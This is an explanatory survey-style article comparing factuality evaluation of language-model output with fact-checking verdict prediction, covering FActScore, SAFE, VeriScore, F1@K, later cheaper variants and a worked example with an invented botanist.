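# Factuality evaluation and fact-checking prediction: two ways to assess whether a model's statements are correct

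## What the two tasks take in, put out and measure

Factuality evaluation and fact-checking prediction are natural language processing tasks that compare statements with evidence. Factuality evaluation takes a text that a language model has written and measures how much of it is correct. Fact-checking prediction takes a statement from any source and outputs a label such as "supported" or "refuted". Researchers also call this second task claim verification, veracity prediction or verdict prediction.

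The two tasks use mostly the same components, and the same program can be used in both, but they measure different systems. Factuality evaluation measures the model that makes the statements, so a laboratory might report that 90% of a chatbot's statements are correct. Fact-checking prediction measures the checker, so 90% accuracy on a fact-checking dataset means that the checker judged 90% of the claims correctly.

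### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be right or wrong. Many sentences are not claims. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives two examples: "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is a matter of taste. An atomic claim is a short claim that contains one piece of information.

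The evidence source is the set of documents a checker may consult, such as Wikipedia, a collection of journal abstracts or web search results. Most systems assume it is reliable. Guo and colleagues describe the usual practice as treating whatever the system can retrieve from the source as evidence, and defining veracity as agreement with that evidence. A few checkers use no evidence source. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), for example, examines how well a language model can judge atomic claims from its internal knowledge alone.

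A verdict is the label a claim receives. The simplest scheme has two labels, and a common extension adds a third for claims without enough evidence. Some datasets also have a label for conflicting evidence, and others copy journalists' graded scales, which include labels such as "half true". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself, so they can't justify calling a claim true or false.

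The generator is the language model whose text is being assessed. The verifier is the person or system that judges a claim against evidence. The same language model can play either role, and sometimes plays both in one experiment. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) raises a concern about circularity in this arrangement, since a judge may share the biases of the model it is judging.

### Which system gets the grade

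Factuality evaluation starts from a set of prompts. The generator answers them, and a program or a person splits each answer into claims. The verifier then looks up evidence for each claim and gives a verdict, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. The usual score is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the evidence source supports. A generator could reach 100% precision by writing one safe sentence, so *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures factual recall, which is how many of the facts relevant to the question appear in the answer.

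Verdict prediction uses a dataset of claims labeled with the correct verdicts. The verifier receives a claim, finds or receives evidence, and outputs a label, which researchers compare with the reference label. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as the standard measures, and warns that they can mislead when the labels are unbalanced. A verifier that answered "refuted" every time would be 80% accurate on a dataset in which 80% of the claims are false. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label, would be much lower.

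| | Factuality evaluation | Verdict prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A finished text by a generator | A claim by any author |
| Output | A score, usually a percentage | A verdict |
| Unit | Usually the atomic claim, sometimes the sentence or whole text | The claim as it stands, simple or complex |
| Labels | Often only "supported" and "not supported" | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence; in some datasets conflicting evidence or degrees of truth |
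| System graded | The generator | The verifier |
| Reference verdicts | Usually none in advance | Part of the dataset |

The last row matters because in factuality evaluation the claims come from the generator's own text, so, as *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) points out, there are no annotated verdicts to compare against. The generator may even invent a claim that no document addresses. The evaluator has to rely on the verifier, and the verifier's mistakes affect the generator's score. These mistakes can be serious. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 test in which a verifier using GPT-4 and Google search reached an F1 of only 0.63 at identifying false claims.

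Careful evaluators therefore test their verifier as well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of factuality benchmarks from Google, reports scores for both generators and a verifier. In one benchmark, models answer questions about images, and an automatic judge decides whether each answer covers the essential facts without contradicting anything known. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 46.9% of the questions. The researchers also tested the judge by comparing its findings of contradiction with those of human annotators, and it scored a macro F1 of 78.2 out of 100. This second test amounts to a small verdict-prediction experiment inside a factuality evaluation.

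### A worked example

Suppose that a user asks a language model for a short biography of Tilda Verrano, an invented botanist, and the model writes:

"Tilda Verrano was an Italian botanist. She grew up in Trieste, studied at the University of Padua and specialised in alpine mosses. She wrote a field guide to mosses, which appeared in 1958. She also directed a botanical garden, spoke fluent Slovene and kept bees."

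The evidence source is an encyclopedia with an article on Verrano. A verifier that splits the text into atomic claims and checks each one gets this result:

| Claim | In the encyclopedia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verrano was a botanist | Yes | Supported |
| 2. She was Italian | Yes | Supported |
| 3. She grew up in Trieste | Yes | Supported |
| 4. She studied at the University of Padua | Yes | Supported |
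| 5. She specialised in alpine mosses | Yes | Supported |
| 6. She wrote a field guide to mosses | Yes | Supported |
| 7. The guide appeared in 1958 | The year there is 1963 | Refuted |
| 8. She directed a botanical garden | Yes | Supported |
| 9. She spoke fluent Slovene | No mention | Not enough evidence |
| 10. She kept bees | No mention | Not enough evidence |

Seven of the biography's ten claims are supported, so its factual precision is 70%. One claim, a wrong date, contradicts the source, so the rate of contradicted claims is 10%. The encyclopedia doesn't cover the remaining two claims, and a score with only two labels gives them the same label as the wrong date.

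If the verifier is given the whole paragraph as one long claim, the verdict is "refuted", because all ten parts must be right and the date is wrong. If the model had written 1963, the verdict would have been "not enough evidence", because the evidence doesn't settle the parts about the Slovene and the bees. These figures and verdicts all correctly describe the same fifty or so words, but a reader can't tell from the percentage which claim is false, or from the single verdict how much of the rest is right.

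Longer texts are also more likely to be judged incorrect when one verdict covers the whole text. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a text of ten claims has about a 60% chance of containing no errors (0.95^10), and a text of twenty claims has about a 36% chance.

The choice of unit can change which model looks worse. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, shows the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim for each of four models. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of incorrect claims than o3 (12.9% against 12.7%), but o3 had a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). Length may explain part of this, since o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response against 6.8 for GPT-4o and so had more chances for an error. Severity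 may also have contributed, because the second rate counts only major errors.

### One task inside the other

Each row of the Verrano table is an instance of verdict prediction. Most automatic factuality evaluations also predict verdicts, running a verifier on each claim and adding up the results. The line between the two tasks is therefore less clear than it first appears.

*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) describes factuality evaluation as measuring the reliability of content after it has been generated, and fact-checking prediction as an end-to-end system that produces a verdict. Yet one of its examples of factuality evaluation is Self-Checker, a pipeline that extracts claims, writes search queries, selects evidence and then predicts whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim. Since that last step is verdict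 prediction, the two tasks differ in purpose rather than in whether they produce verdicts. Factuality evaluation uses verdicts to measure the reliability of generated content, while fact-checking prediction treats the verdict as the end product.

Vykopal and colleagues note that researchers have also borrowed from factuality evaluation for fact-checking prediction, using the claim-splitting components of several factuality scores to break up complicated claims before predicting a verdict.

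A text doesn't have to be split into claims before it is assessed. *Truth or Mirage?* (Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues, 2026) treats factuality evaluation as giving a whole passage one label, "factual" or "unfactual". To build the dataset, the researchers had GPT-4 extract the claims from a Wikipedia passage, falsify one of them, and write two new versions of the passage, one correct and one containing the error. In their example, a passage with five claims about the Amazon rainforest places most of the forest in Peru instead of Brazil. The altered passage would score 80% if each claim were graded separately, but in this task the whole passage counts as unfactual. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled 60% of the passages correctly without outside documents and 68% with retrieved evidence. The paper calls the task factuality evaluation because the input is a machine-written text of several claims,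 but the benchmark grades the verifier, so it belongs with verdict prediction. Since a task's name is a poor guide, it is safer to classify the task by which system would get a better score if it improved.

### True, supported or faithful

Both tasks need a standard of correctness, but writers often use the same terms for three different standards. A claim can be true in the world, supported by a chosen evidence source, or faithful to a particular document given to the generator, such as an article it was asked to summarise.

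Claim 7 in the biography shows that a claim can be true without agreeing with the chosen source or with a document the user supplies. Suppose the encyclopedia has the year wrong, and the first edition of Verrano's field guide did appear in 1958. Then the claim is true, although the encyclopedia refutes it. If the user had also pasted in an obituary that dates the guide to 1960 and asked the model to summarize it, the model's "1958" would be unfaithful to the obituary but still true.

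Verifiers can't directly check whether a claim is true, so they compare it with documents. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *FACTSCORE*. Their score, FActScore, measures the share of claims that a given source supports, not whether those claims are true everywhere. The score therefore means little without the name of the source. The same biography might score 70% against an encyclopedia and 85% against the open web.

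Faithfulness came first in research on automatic summaries, where the source document is always available to check against. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to read 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by automatic systems and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. Unsupported material can still be correct. For example, a system outside the annotated set correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about the London mayoral election, which never mentioned the year. In the annotated summaries, however, over 90% of the information from outside the articles was wrong. Models with prior training on large amounts of text made more correct additions than the others, which suggests that faithfulness and factual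 correctness will differ more often as models are trained to reproduce more facts.

In the opposite case, faithfulness requires a false statement. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless would then be a hallucination, even though it is true. *FaithBench* also attributes part of the general confusion to the word "hallucination", which some researchers use for content that world knowledge does not support and others use for content that departs from the input.

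Two models can rank differently depending on the standard of factuality used. Cheng and colleagues keep separate benchmarks for answers that must stay within a supplied document and answers that draw on knowledge of the world. On the document benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%. On the benchmark that allows web search, the newer model led by 83.8% to 63.9%. The benchmarks use different questions, so the standard alone may not explain the reversal, but calling either model "more factual" without naming the standard would have no clear meaning.

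### Two lines of research

Verdict prediction grew out of journalism. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, proposed that computers take on the work of organisations such as PolitiFact and Full Fact, which check the statements of politicians and other public figures. They kept 106 of 221 statements that journalists had already checked, choosing those they thought anyone could settle objectively and leaving out predictions, claims about causes and matters of policy. Journalists publish an analysis with each verdict, and Vlachos and Riedel wanted systems to do the same. But they could not define a single correct analysis for a statement, so they restricted the task to predicting the verdict, which a program can score. Larger datasets followed, including FEVER, with 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia sentences, and AVeriTeC, with about 4,600 claims and four possible verdicts. More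 recent systems also write short justifications and, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), full fact-checking articles.

Factuality evaluation grew out of grading machine-written text. The early measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, so a summary can score well and still get the date wrong. FactCC (2020) is a classifier trained on deliberately altered summaries to detect contradictions with the source document. When chatbots began to write long answers without a source document, evaluators had to find evidence themselves. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes the resulting methods, which break an answer into atomic claims and check each one, beginning with FActScore for biographies and continuing with SAFE, which covers other subjects.

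The two lines of work now overlap in practice. Full Fact (2026), one of the organisations whose work Vlachos and Riedel had hoped to automate, asked AI chatbots about fake content and false claims in circulation. Several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its own checks.

Surveys have kept the older division. Guo and colleagues organise theirs around the journalist's workflow of finding a claim, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and justifying it. Wang and colleagues start from the language model, ask how often it errs, why, and how to improve it, and treat automatic fact-checkers as measuring tools. Rahman and colleagues put both subjects in their title and treat them together. This shows how much the methods overlap, but readers have to work out which system a given metric is applied to. Vykopal and colleagues sort 199 papers by the language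 model's job (producing data, making predictions or evaluating). This arrangement is the most useful for telling the tasks apart because one model can appear under several headings.

Researchers disagree about what a good check should look like. Min and colleagues hold that a long text needs a score built up claim by claim, and SAFE later took the same approach. Work from Vlachos and Riedel through FEVER and AVeriTeC calls for a verdict on the claim as its author made it, backed by evidence. A third approach, which includes the small verifier MiniCheck, trains one model to judge whether a document supports a statement and uses it whether the statement came from a person or a machine.

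## The case for scoring a text claim by claim

Long answers from language models usually mix correct and incorrect statements, so a single verdict on a whole answer loses much of what a checker has learned about it. Min and colleagues found that even individual sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

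Evaluators have tried two ways of scoring text in units larger than a claim. Some add a label for partial support, but annotators must decide how much support is enough, and Min and colleagues warn that this can lead to low agreement. Others accept a text only if the evidence supports every part of it. Under that rule, a biography with two thirds of its claims right scores zero, the same as one with a tenth right.

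The all-or-nothing rule can also hide progress, because longer texts are more likely to contain an error. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each. If a generator cut its error rate from 20% to 10% of claims, nearly all biographies of that length would still fail, but the share of correct claims would rise from 80% to 90%.

Separate verdicts also let readers see which statements to distrust, and researchers can sort the verdicts by subject or by position in the text to find where a generator makes errors. A short claim is easier to check, because it can serve as a search query and a verifier can often settle it with one passage.

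### From text to score

A full claim-by-claim evaluation has six steps.

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the text into short statements, usually working through it one sentence at a time. In the biography of Tilda Verrano, the sentence about the field guide contains two claims: that she wrote it, and that it appeared in 1958.
2. Decontextualize them. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It appeared in 1958" becomes "Tilda Verrano's field guide to mosses appeared in 1958".
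3. Drop what evidence cannot settle. If the biography had called the drawings in the guide charming, the evaluator would leave that opinion out.
4. Retrieve evidence. The evaluator sends the claim, or a query written from it, to a search engine or a document collection and gets back a handful of passages.
5. Judge each claim against the passages. Here the verifier finds the year 1963 and rejects the claim.
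6. Aggregate the verdicts into a score, here a precision of 70%.

A mistake in an early step affects everything after it. If the evaluator skipped the second step and searched for "It appeared in 1958", the results would not be about Verrano, and the verifier would probably reject the claim even if the date were right. Most changes to the procedure since 2023 therefore concern the first three steps.

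### FActScore

FActScore, from 2023, is the model for most later methods. Let C be the evidence source, y a text and A the list of atomic claims in y. The score of the text is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

The sum runs over every claim a in A, |A| is the number of claims, and the bracketed term is 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a generator M is the average over the prompts x that it answers:

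FActScore(M) = E[f(M(x)) | M answers x]

The formula excludes refusals, so a generator can raise its score by declining to write about people it knows little about. It also averages within each text before averaging across texts, so a claim in a ten-claim biography has three times the weight of a claim in a thirty-claim biography. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

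They state three assumptions behind the definition:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim.
- Every claim matters equally. Verrano's bees count for as much as her profession.
- The passages in the source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

The score measures whether a source supports each claim because Min and colleagues think claims should be judged against whatever source a text's users trust. Researchers who check scientific claims had already adopted this view, since scientific papers often contradict each other. When the source is incomplete, the score can count a claim as unsupported even though other sources support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, none supported by Wikipedia, and found support for three when they searched the whole web.

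### The study of 183 biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia for their human study because they fit the three assumptions fairly well. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective facts, and Wikipedia covers people thoroughly, with few contradictions. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked three systems of the time for a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

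InstructGPT first split every biography into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
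| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Approximate score without irrelevant claims | 49% | 65% | 85% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The fourth row is calculated from the label shares that Min and colleagues published. FActScore keeps irrelevant claims in its denominator, so they lower the score as much as errors do. Many of them elaborate on an earlier mistake. For example, if a biography wrongly gives an actor a part in a television series, the claim that the series is a television series is irrelevant. PerplexityAI produced a different kind, because it often copied search results about something else. Excluding irrelevant claims increases its lead over ChatGPT from about 13 points to about 21, so the third step of the procedure can change a comparison considerably.

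Scores were much lower for less famous people. ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known people and 16% on the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score fell by half in relative terms, even though it had access to a search engine. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography, a pattern Min and colleagues could find only because they had a verdict for each claim. They suggest that the facts a biography opens with, such as nationality and profession, are common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones.

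PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so the researchers examined 30 of its unsupported claims. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Another seven looked wrong after a person read the whole page, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. The remaining ten were five opinions, one irrelevant remark, one inconsistency within Wikipedia and three mistakes by the annotators, so a third of this small sample were not clear factual errors by the generator.

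The agreement figures in the table come from the tenth of the data that two people labelled. They support the assumption that the verdicts are beyond dispute, but only for this kind of text and annotator. About 70% of the disagreements concerned claims that were open to interpretation, such as the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia's title for him is "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but he patented a metal detector some decades after Alexander Graham Bell had invented one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports lower agreement on claims from the same dataset. Two graduate students independently labelled 200 of them and agreed on 73%, while a small language model, gpt-5-nano, agreed with each student on about 77%. The students' lack of fact-checking experience may partly explain the lower agreement. If people agree on only about three claims in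 four, a program can't be expected to match any one of them much more often.

Min and colleagues also automated the last steps with a language model and a retrieval system. Their best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each generator. Researchers could then score thousands of texts without paying annotators, and use of FActScore spread quickly.

### SAFE and the open web

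FActScore works best when an encyclopedia has an article about the subject of the text. Checking an answer about how central banks set interest rates may require facts from many pages, some of them recent. Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. They paired it with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics to draw out long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's standard set-up uses GPT-3.5-turbo as the verifier.

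SAFE keeps FActScore's instructions for extracting claims and adds two steps. A language model replaces vague references in each claim with names, and it decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. SAFE drops irrelevant claims. These steps make SAFE usable on almost any subject, but they also make it more resource-intensive. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) counted about 125 calls to a language model and 94 searches for an average answer of 465 words.

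SAFE has done poorly in later comparisons with human annotators. For *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people extract and check the claims in 400 long answers. The human annotations gave the answers an average score of 0.79 out of 1, while SAFE gave them 0.96. Wang and colleagues compared verdicts on individual sentences, using GPT-4o-mini as SAFE's language model. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a verifier's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so that guessing scores 50%. SAFE reached 53.5% over three datasets and 58.7% on biographies. Both teams were presenting their own methods, so some caution is warranted, but both results are what one would expect from a verifier that accepts too many claims.

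### VeriScore and verifiable claims

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) blamed much of the trouble on extraction. FActScore leaves pronouns unresolved, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." It also extracts everything in the text, which does little harm in a biography but a good deal in an answer with advice, examples or jokes. SAFE reused FActScore's instructions and has the same problem. Song and colleagues found it extracting "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number." It also drew four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Overlapping claims distort the score because they count the same fact several times, whether it is right or wrong.

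They also objected to SAFE's extra steps. The relevance check sometimes removed claims that were worth checking, and GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another. Wei and colleagues had tested SAFE only on biographies, so its accuracy on other subjects was unknown.

VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation that identify it. They dropped the requirement that claims be as small as possible, because splitting a sentence can lose part of its meaning. For example, a checker might confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he had a reputation as a martial artist, without confirming that the victory solidified his reputation. The language model reads up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after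 it, so that it can resolve pronouns without a separate revision step.

Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. The researchers had asked them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to exclude, and had left out SAFE's relevance check to save money. The comparison therefore shows that VeriScore's filter removes unverifiable claims, but not that its final scores are better. Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from short stories, which contain almost nothing to check.

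VeriScore checks each claim against the titles and snippets (short text extracts) of up to ten Google results. Annotators who used these results to check 320 claims found 55% supported, about 3% contradicted, and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into a single "unsupported" label.

Estimates of VeriScore's accuracy vary with the annotators and the subject. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a kappa of 0.65 between VeriScore and human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both annotators agreed on a claim, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its errors tend to make generators look worse than they are. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.27, using annotators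 with degrees in the relevant fields. The kappa among those annotators was only 0.30, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the claims more than a fault in VeriScore. They also worked mainly from VeriScore's search results, which could have raised their agreement with it.

### F1@K

Factual precision rewards a generator for saying little. SAFE's developers responded with F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of how much correct information a text contains, and VeriScore uses it too. Let S be the number of supported claims in a text, |C| the number of all its claims, and K the number of supported claims that an evaluator considers enough. Then

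P = S / |C|

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. P is precision. R is a form of recall that grows with each supported claim until there are K of them, and then stays at 1. The harmonic mean of the two is low if either is low.

The Verrano biography has seven supported claims out of ten. With K = 20, its precision is 0.70, its recall is 7/20 = 0.35, and

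F1@20 = (2 × 0.70 × 0.35) / (0.70 + 0.35) = 0.49 / 1.05 ≈ 0.47

A one-claim answer, "Tilda Verrano was a botanist", would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.05, so it would score about 0.10. A longer biography with 20 supported claims out of 30 would score 0.80, even though its precision of 0.67 would be slightly lower than the original's.

As long as a text has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K). The score depends heavily on K. The Verrano biography scores 0.82 if K is 7 and 0.19 if K is 64. Under this formula, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the Verrano biography with K = 20, that threshold is about 23%, so adding a claim that is probably wrong can still raise the expected score.

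Published results show the same sensitivity to length. In the LongFact figures that *HalluLens* gives, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0, but its score dropped to 66.4 when K rose to 178. Song and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 56.0 and 43.5 on VeriScore. They attributed the gap to length, since the lower-scoring version wrote about nine sentences per answer and the other about sixteen. They doubt that longer answers always deserve a higher score.

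Evaluators also disagree on how to set K. For each type of task, Song and colleagues use the median number of claims produced across all tested generators, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Wan and colleagues object that this is circular, because K then depends on the extraction program and on which generators are compared. Adding a generator that produces many claims can lower all the others' scores. F1@K scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same K and the same extraction method.

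Wan and colleagues also object that F1@K doesn't penalise an answer for making more than K claims. Their replacement, F1@K′, sets K′ to the number of claims that human annotators found in each answer, and lowers the recall term when the number of supported claims is above or below K′. This penalises an extraction program that produces duplicate claims. However, the recall term no longer serves its original purpose of penalising answers that say too little. An answer with a single, correct claim has a K′ of 1 and gets a perfect score, so F1@K′ is better suited to comparing evaluation programs than to comparing generators.

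### Cheaper versions

By 2025 many evaluators were more concerned about how much computation and time scoring took than about how the score was defined. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, found that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, to score a 14-sentence answer. Their VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer, unchanged, as a search query and puts all the results into one long prompt. A single model, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on VeriScore's output, then extracts and judges the claims in one pass. Overall, VeriFastScore runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

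VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 when averaged over each generator's answers. VeriFastScore is therefore good enough for ranking generators but less reliable for judging one answer. The two agree even less on single claims. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave it the same verdict in 66% of cases, gave a different verdict in about 18%, and missed the claim in 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, whose mistakes VeriFastScore has learned to copy, so they are weak evidence of how well VeriFastScore agrees with people.

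The original FActScore depends on commercial models that charge for use and may be withdrawn. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) lets evaluators use any open model instead, and Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to judge them. On ten generators from the original study, the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the old ones but were much lower. GPT-4 got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original versions. Because changing the verifier preserved the ranking but not the percentages, a FActScore reported without its verifier is almost as hard to interpret as one reported without its source. Changing the source affects the results more. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* found only a weak correlation between OpenFActScore and VeriScore, and attributed it to the different evidence they use.

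FaStfact, the program that Wan and colleagues built, saves money both when extracting claims and when checking them. It extracts claims from large chunks of text instead of single sentences, which also reduces duplicates. The same model then gives each claim a provisional verdict without outside evidence. If the model assigns that verdict a high enough probability, FaStfact skips the search. For the remaining claims, it downloads whole web pages, averaging about 7,000 words, and picks out the relevant parts. SAFE and VeriScore use only snippets of about 24 words.

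On the 400 annotated answers, FaStfact's average score was 0.780, close to the human score of 0.792, while VeriScore's was 0.899. FaStfact also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), at about 5,600 per answer compared with about 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. Its average is close to the human one partly because its errors cancel out. Compared with human scores, FaStfact's were too high on biographies (0.677 against 0.522) and too low on a set of open-ended writing tasks (0.774 against 0.889).

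Wang and colleagues later compared four of these methods with their own ElementCheck, which checks simple sentences whole and breaks up only the complicated ones. Coverage is the share of human-labelled sentences for which a method produced a verdict. Accuracy and coverage are averages over three datasets, two of them scientific. VeriFastScore used its own model, and the other methods used GPT-4o-mini.

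| Method | Searches per answer | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 20 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStfact | 5 (page downloads) | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

None of the methods is close to perfectly accurate on single sentences. When Wang and colleagues compared three methods on the same 2,468 sentences of general text, VeriScore reached 74.4%, ElementCheck 73.8% and FaStfact 65.1%. FaStfact did worse than in its developers' own test, mainly because it skipped most of the scientific sentences. VeriScore, the oldest of the three, was about as accurate as ElementCheck, the newest, so the gains since 2024 have been mostly in speed and coverage.

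### Checking against reference facts

Cheaper programs still don't measure whether an answer left out something important, because F1@K counts supported claims regardless of which ones a good answer needs. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem and a remaining weakness in claim extraction.

Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE extracted the fall without the condition. SAFE also missed connections between sentences, such as causes and sequences of events, a little more than once per answer. VeriFact adds a repair step, in which three language models look for incomplete or missing claims and a model then rewrites the incomplete ones and adds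 the missing ones. On a set of answers chosen for having many such faults, repair reduced the share of incomplete claims from 57% to 23%.

When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 25% of the revised claims received a different verdict, with fewer supported and more contradicted. Liu and colleagues conclude that careless claim extraction makes generators look more accurate than they are.

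FactRBench measures omissions using 1,096 real questions, each with a list of reference facts. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from popular human answers. For the rest, they come from the answers of four strong language models, after VeriFact removed the unsupported claims. Recall is the share of the reference facts that appear in an answer, so there is no need to choose a K.

Generators with similar precision can differ in recall. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-32B had precision of 83.3% and 82.8%, but GPT-4o covered 52% of the reference facts and Qwen 44%. Part of that lead may be artificial, because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied reference facts. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied them, GPT-4o's recall was 16.5% and Qwen's was 16.9%. Several people answering the same question will mention many facts that no single good answer needs, so these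 low figures don't necessarily mean that the answers were poor. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, though, an answer whose claims were all supported left out what the question asked for. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1-70B correctly replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't give a reason.

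## The case for predicting a verdict on the whole claim

Verdict prediction directly assesses a specific claim, such as that Tilda Verrano's field guide appeared in 1958, whether the claim came from a language model or a newspaper. A factual precision of 70% for her whole biography is little help to a reader who wants to know whether that date is correct.

Fact-checking prediction also gives every system the same test, whereas in factuality evaluation a model that makes cautious statements faces an easier test than one that makes bold statements. Because the claims are already labelled, researchers can count the errors directly and see which labels cause them. If the claims come from fact-checking organisations, a journalist has already judged each one worth checking.

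A claim can also mislead as a whole even when nothing in it is false. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American politician who said in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The correct label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which a verifier can reach only by considering what the claim leaves out.

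### From claim to justification

Most verifiers follow similar steps. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) illustrates parts of its system, HerO 2, with a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial.

1. Write a query. A language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the program searches for documents that resemble it.
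2. Collect evidence. The program retrieves ten documents and summarises each in a paragraph. One of them describes an image of the letter that spread online in 2011 and came from Scoopertino, a website that invents news about Apple.
3. Turn the evidence into questions and answers. From that summary, the model produces the question "Was the letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs genuine?" and the answer that it was satire.
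4. Predict the verdict. A larger model reads the claim with all ten question-and-answer pairs and chooses a label.

Many systems add a written justification. ClaimCheck (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), which is built around a small open model, records every step in a report that the user can download. It can also search again if the first results leave a gap.

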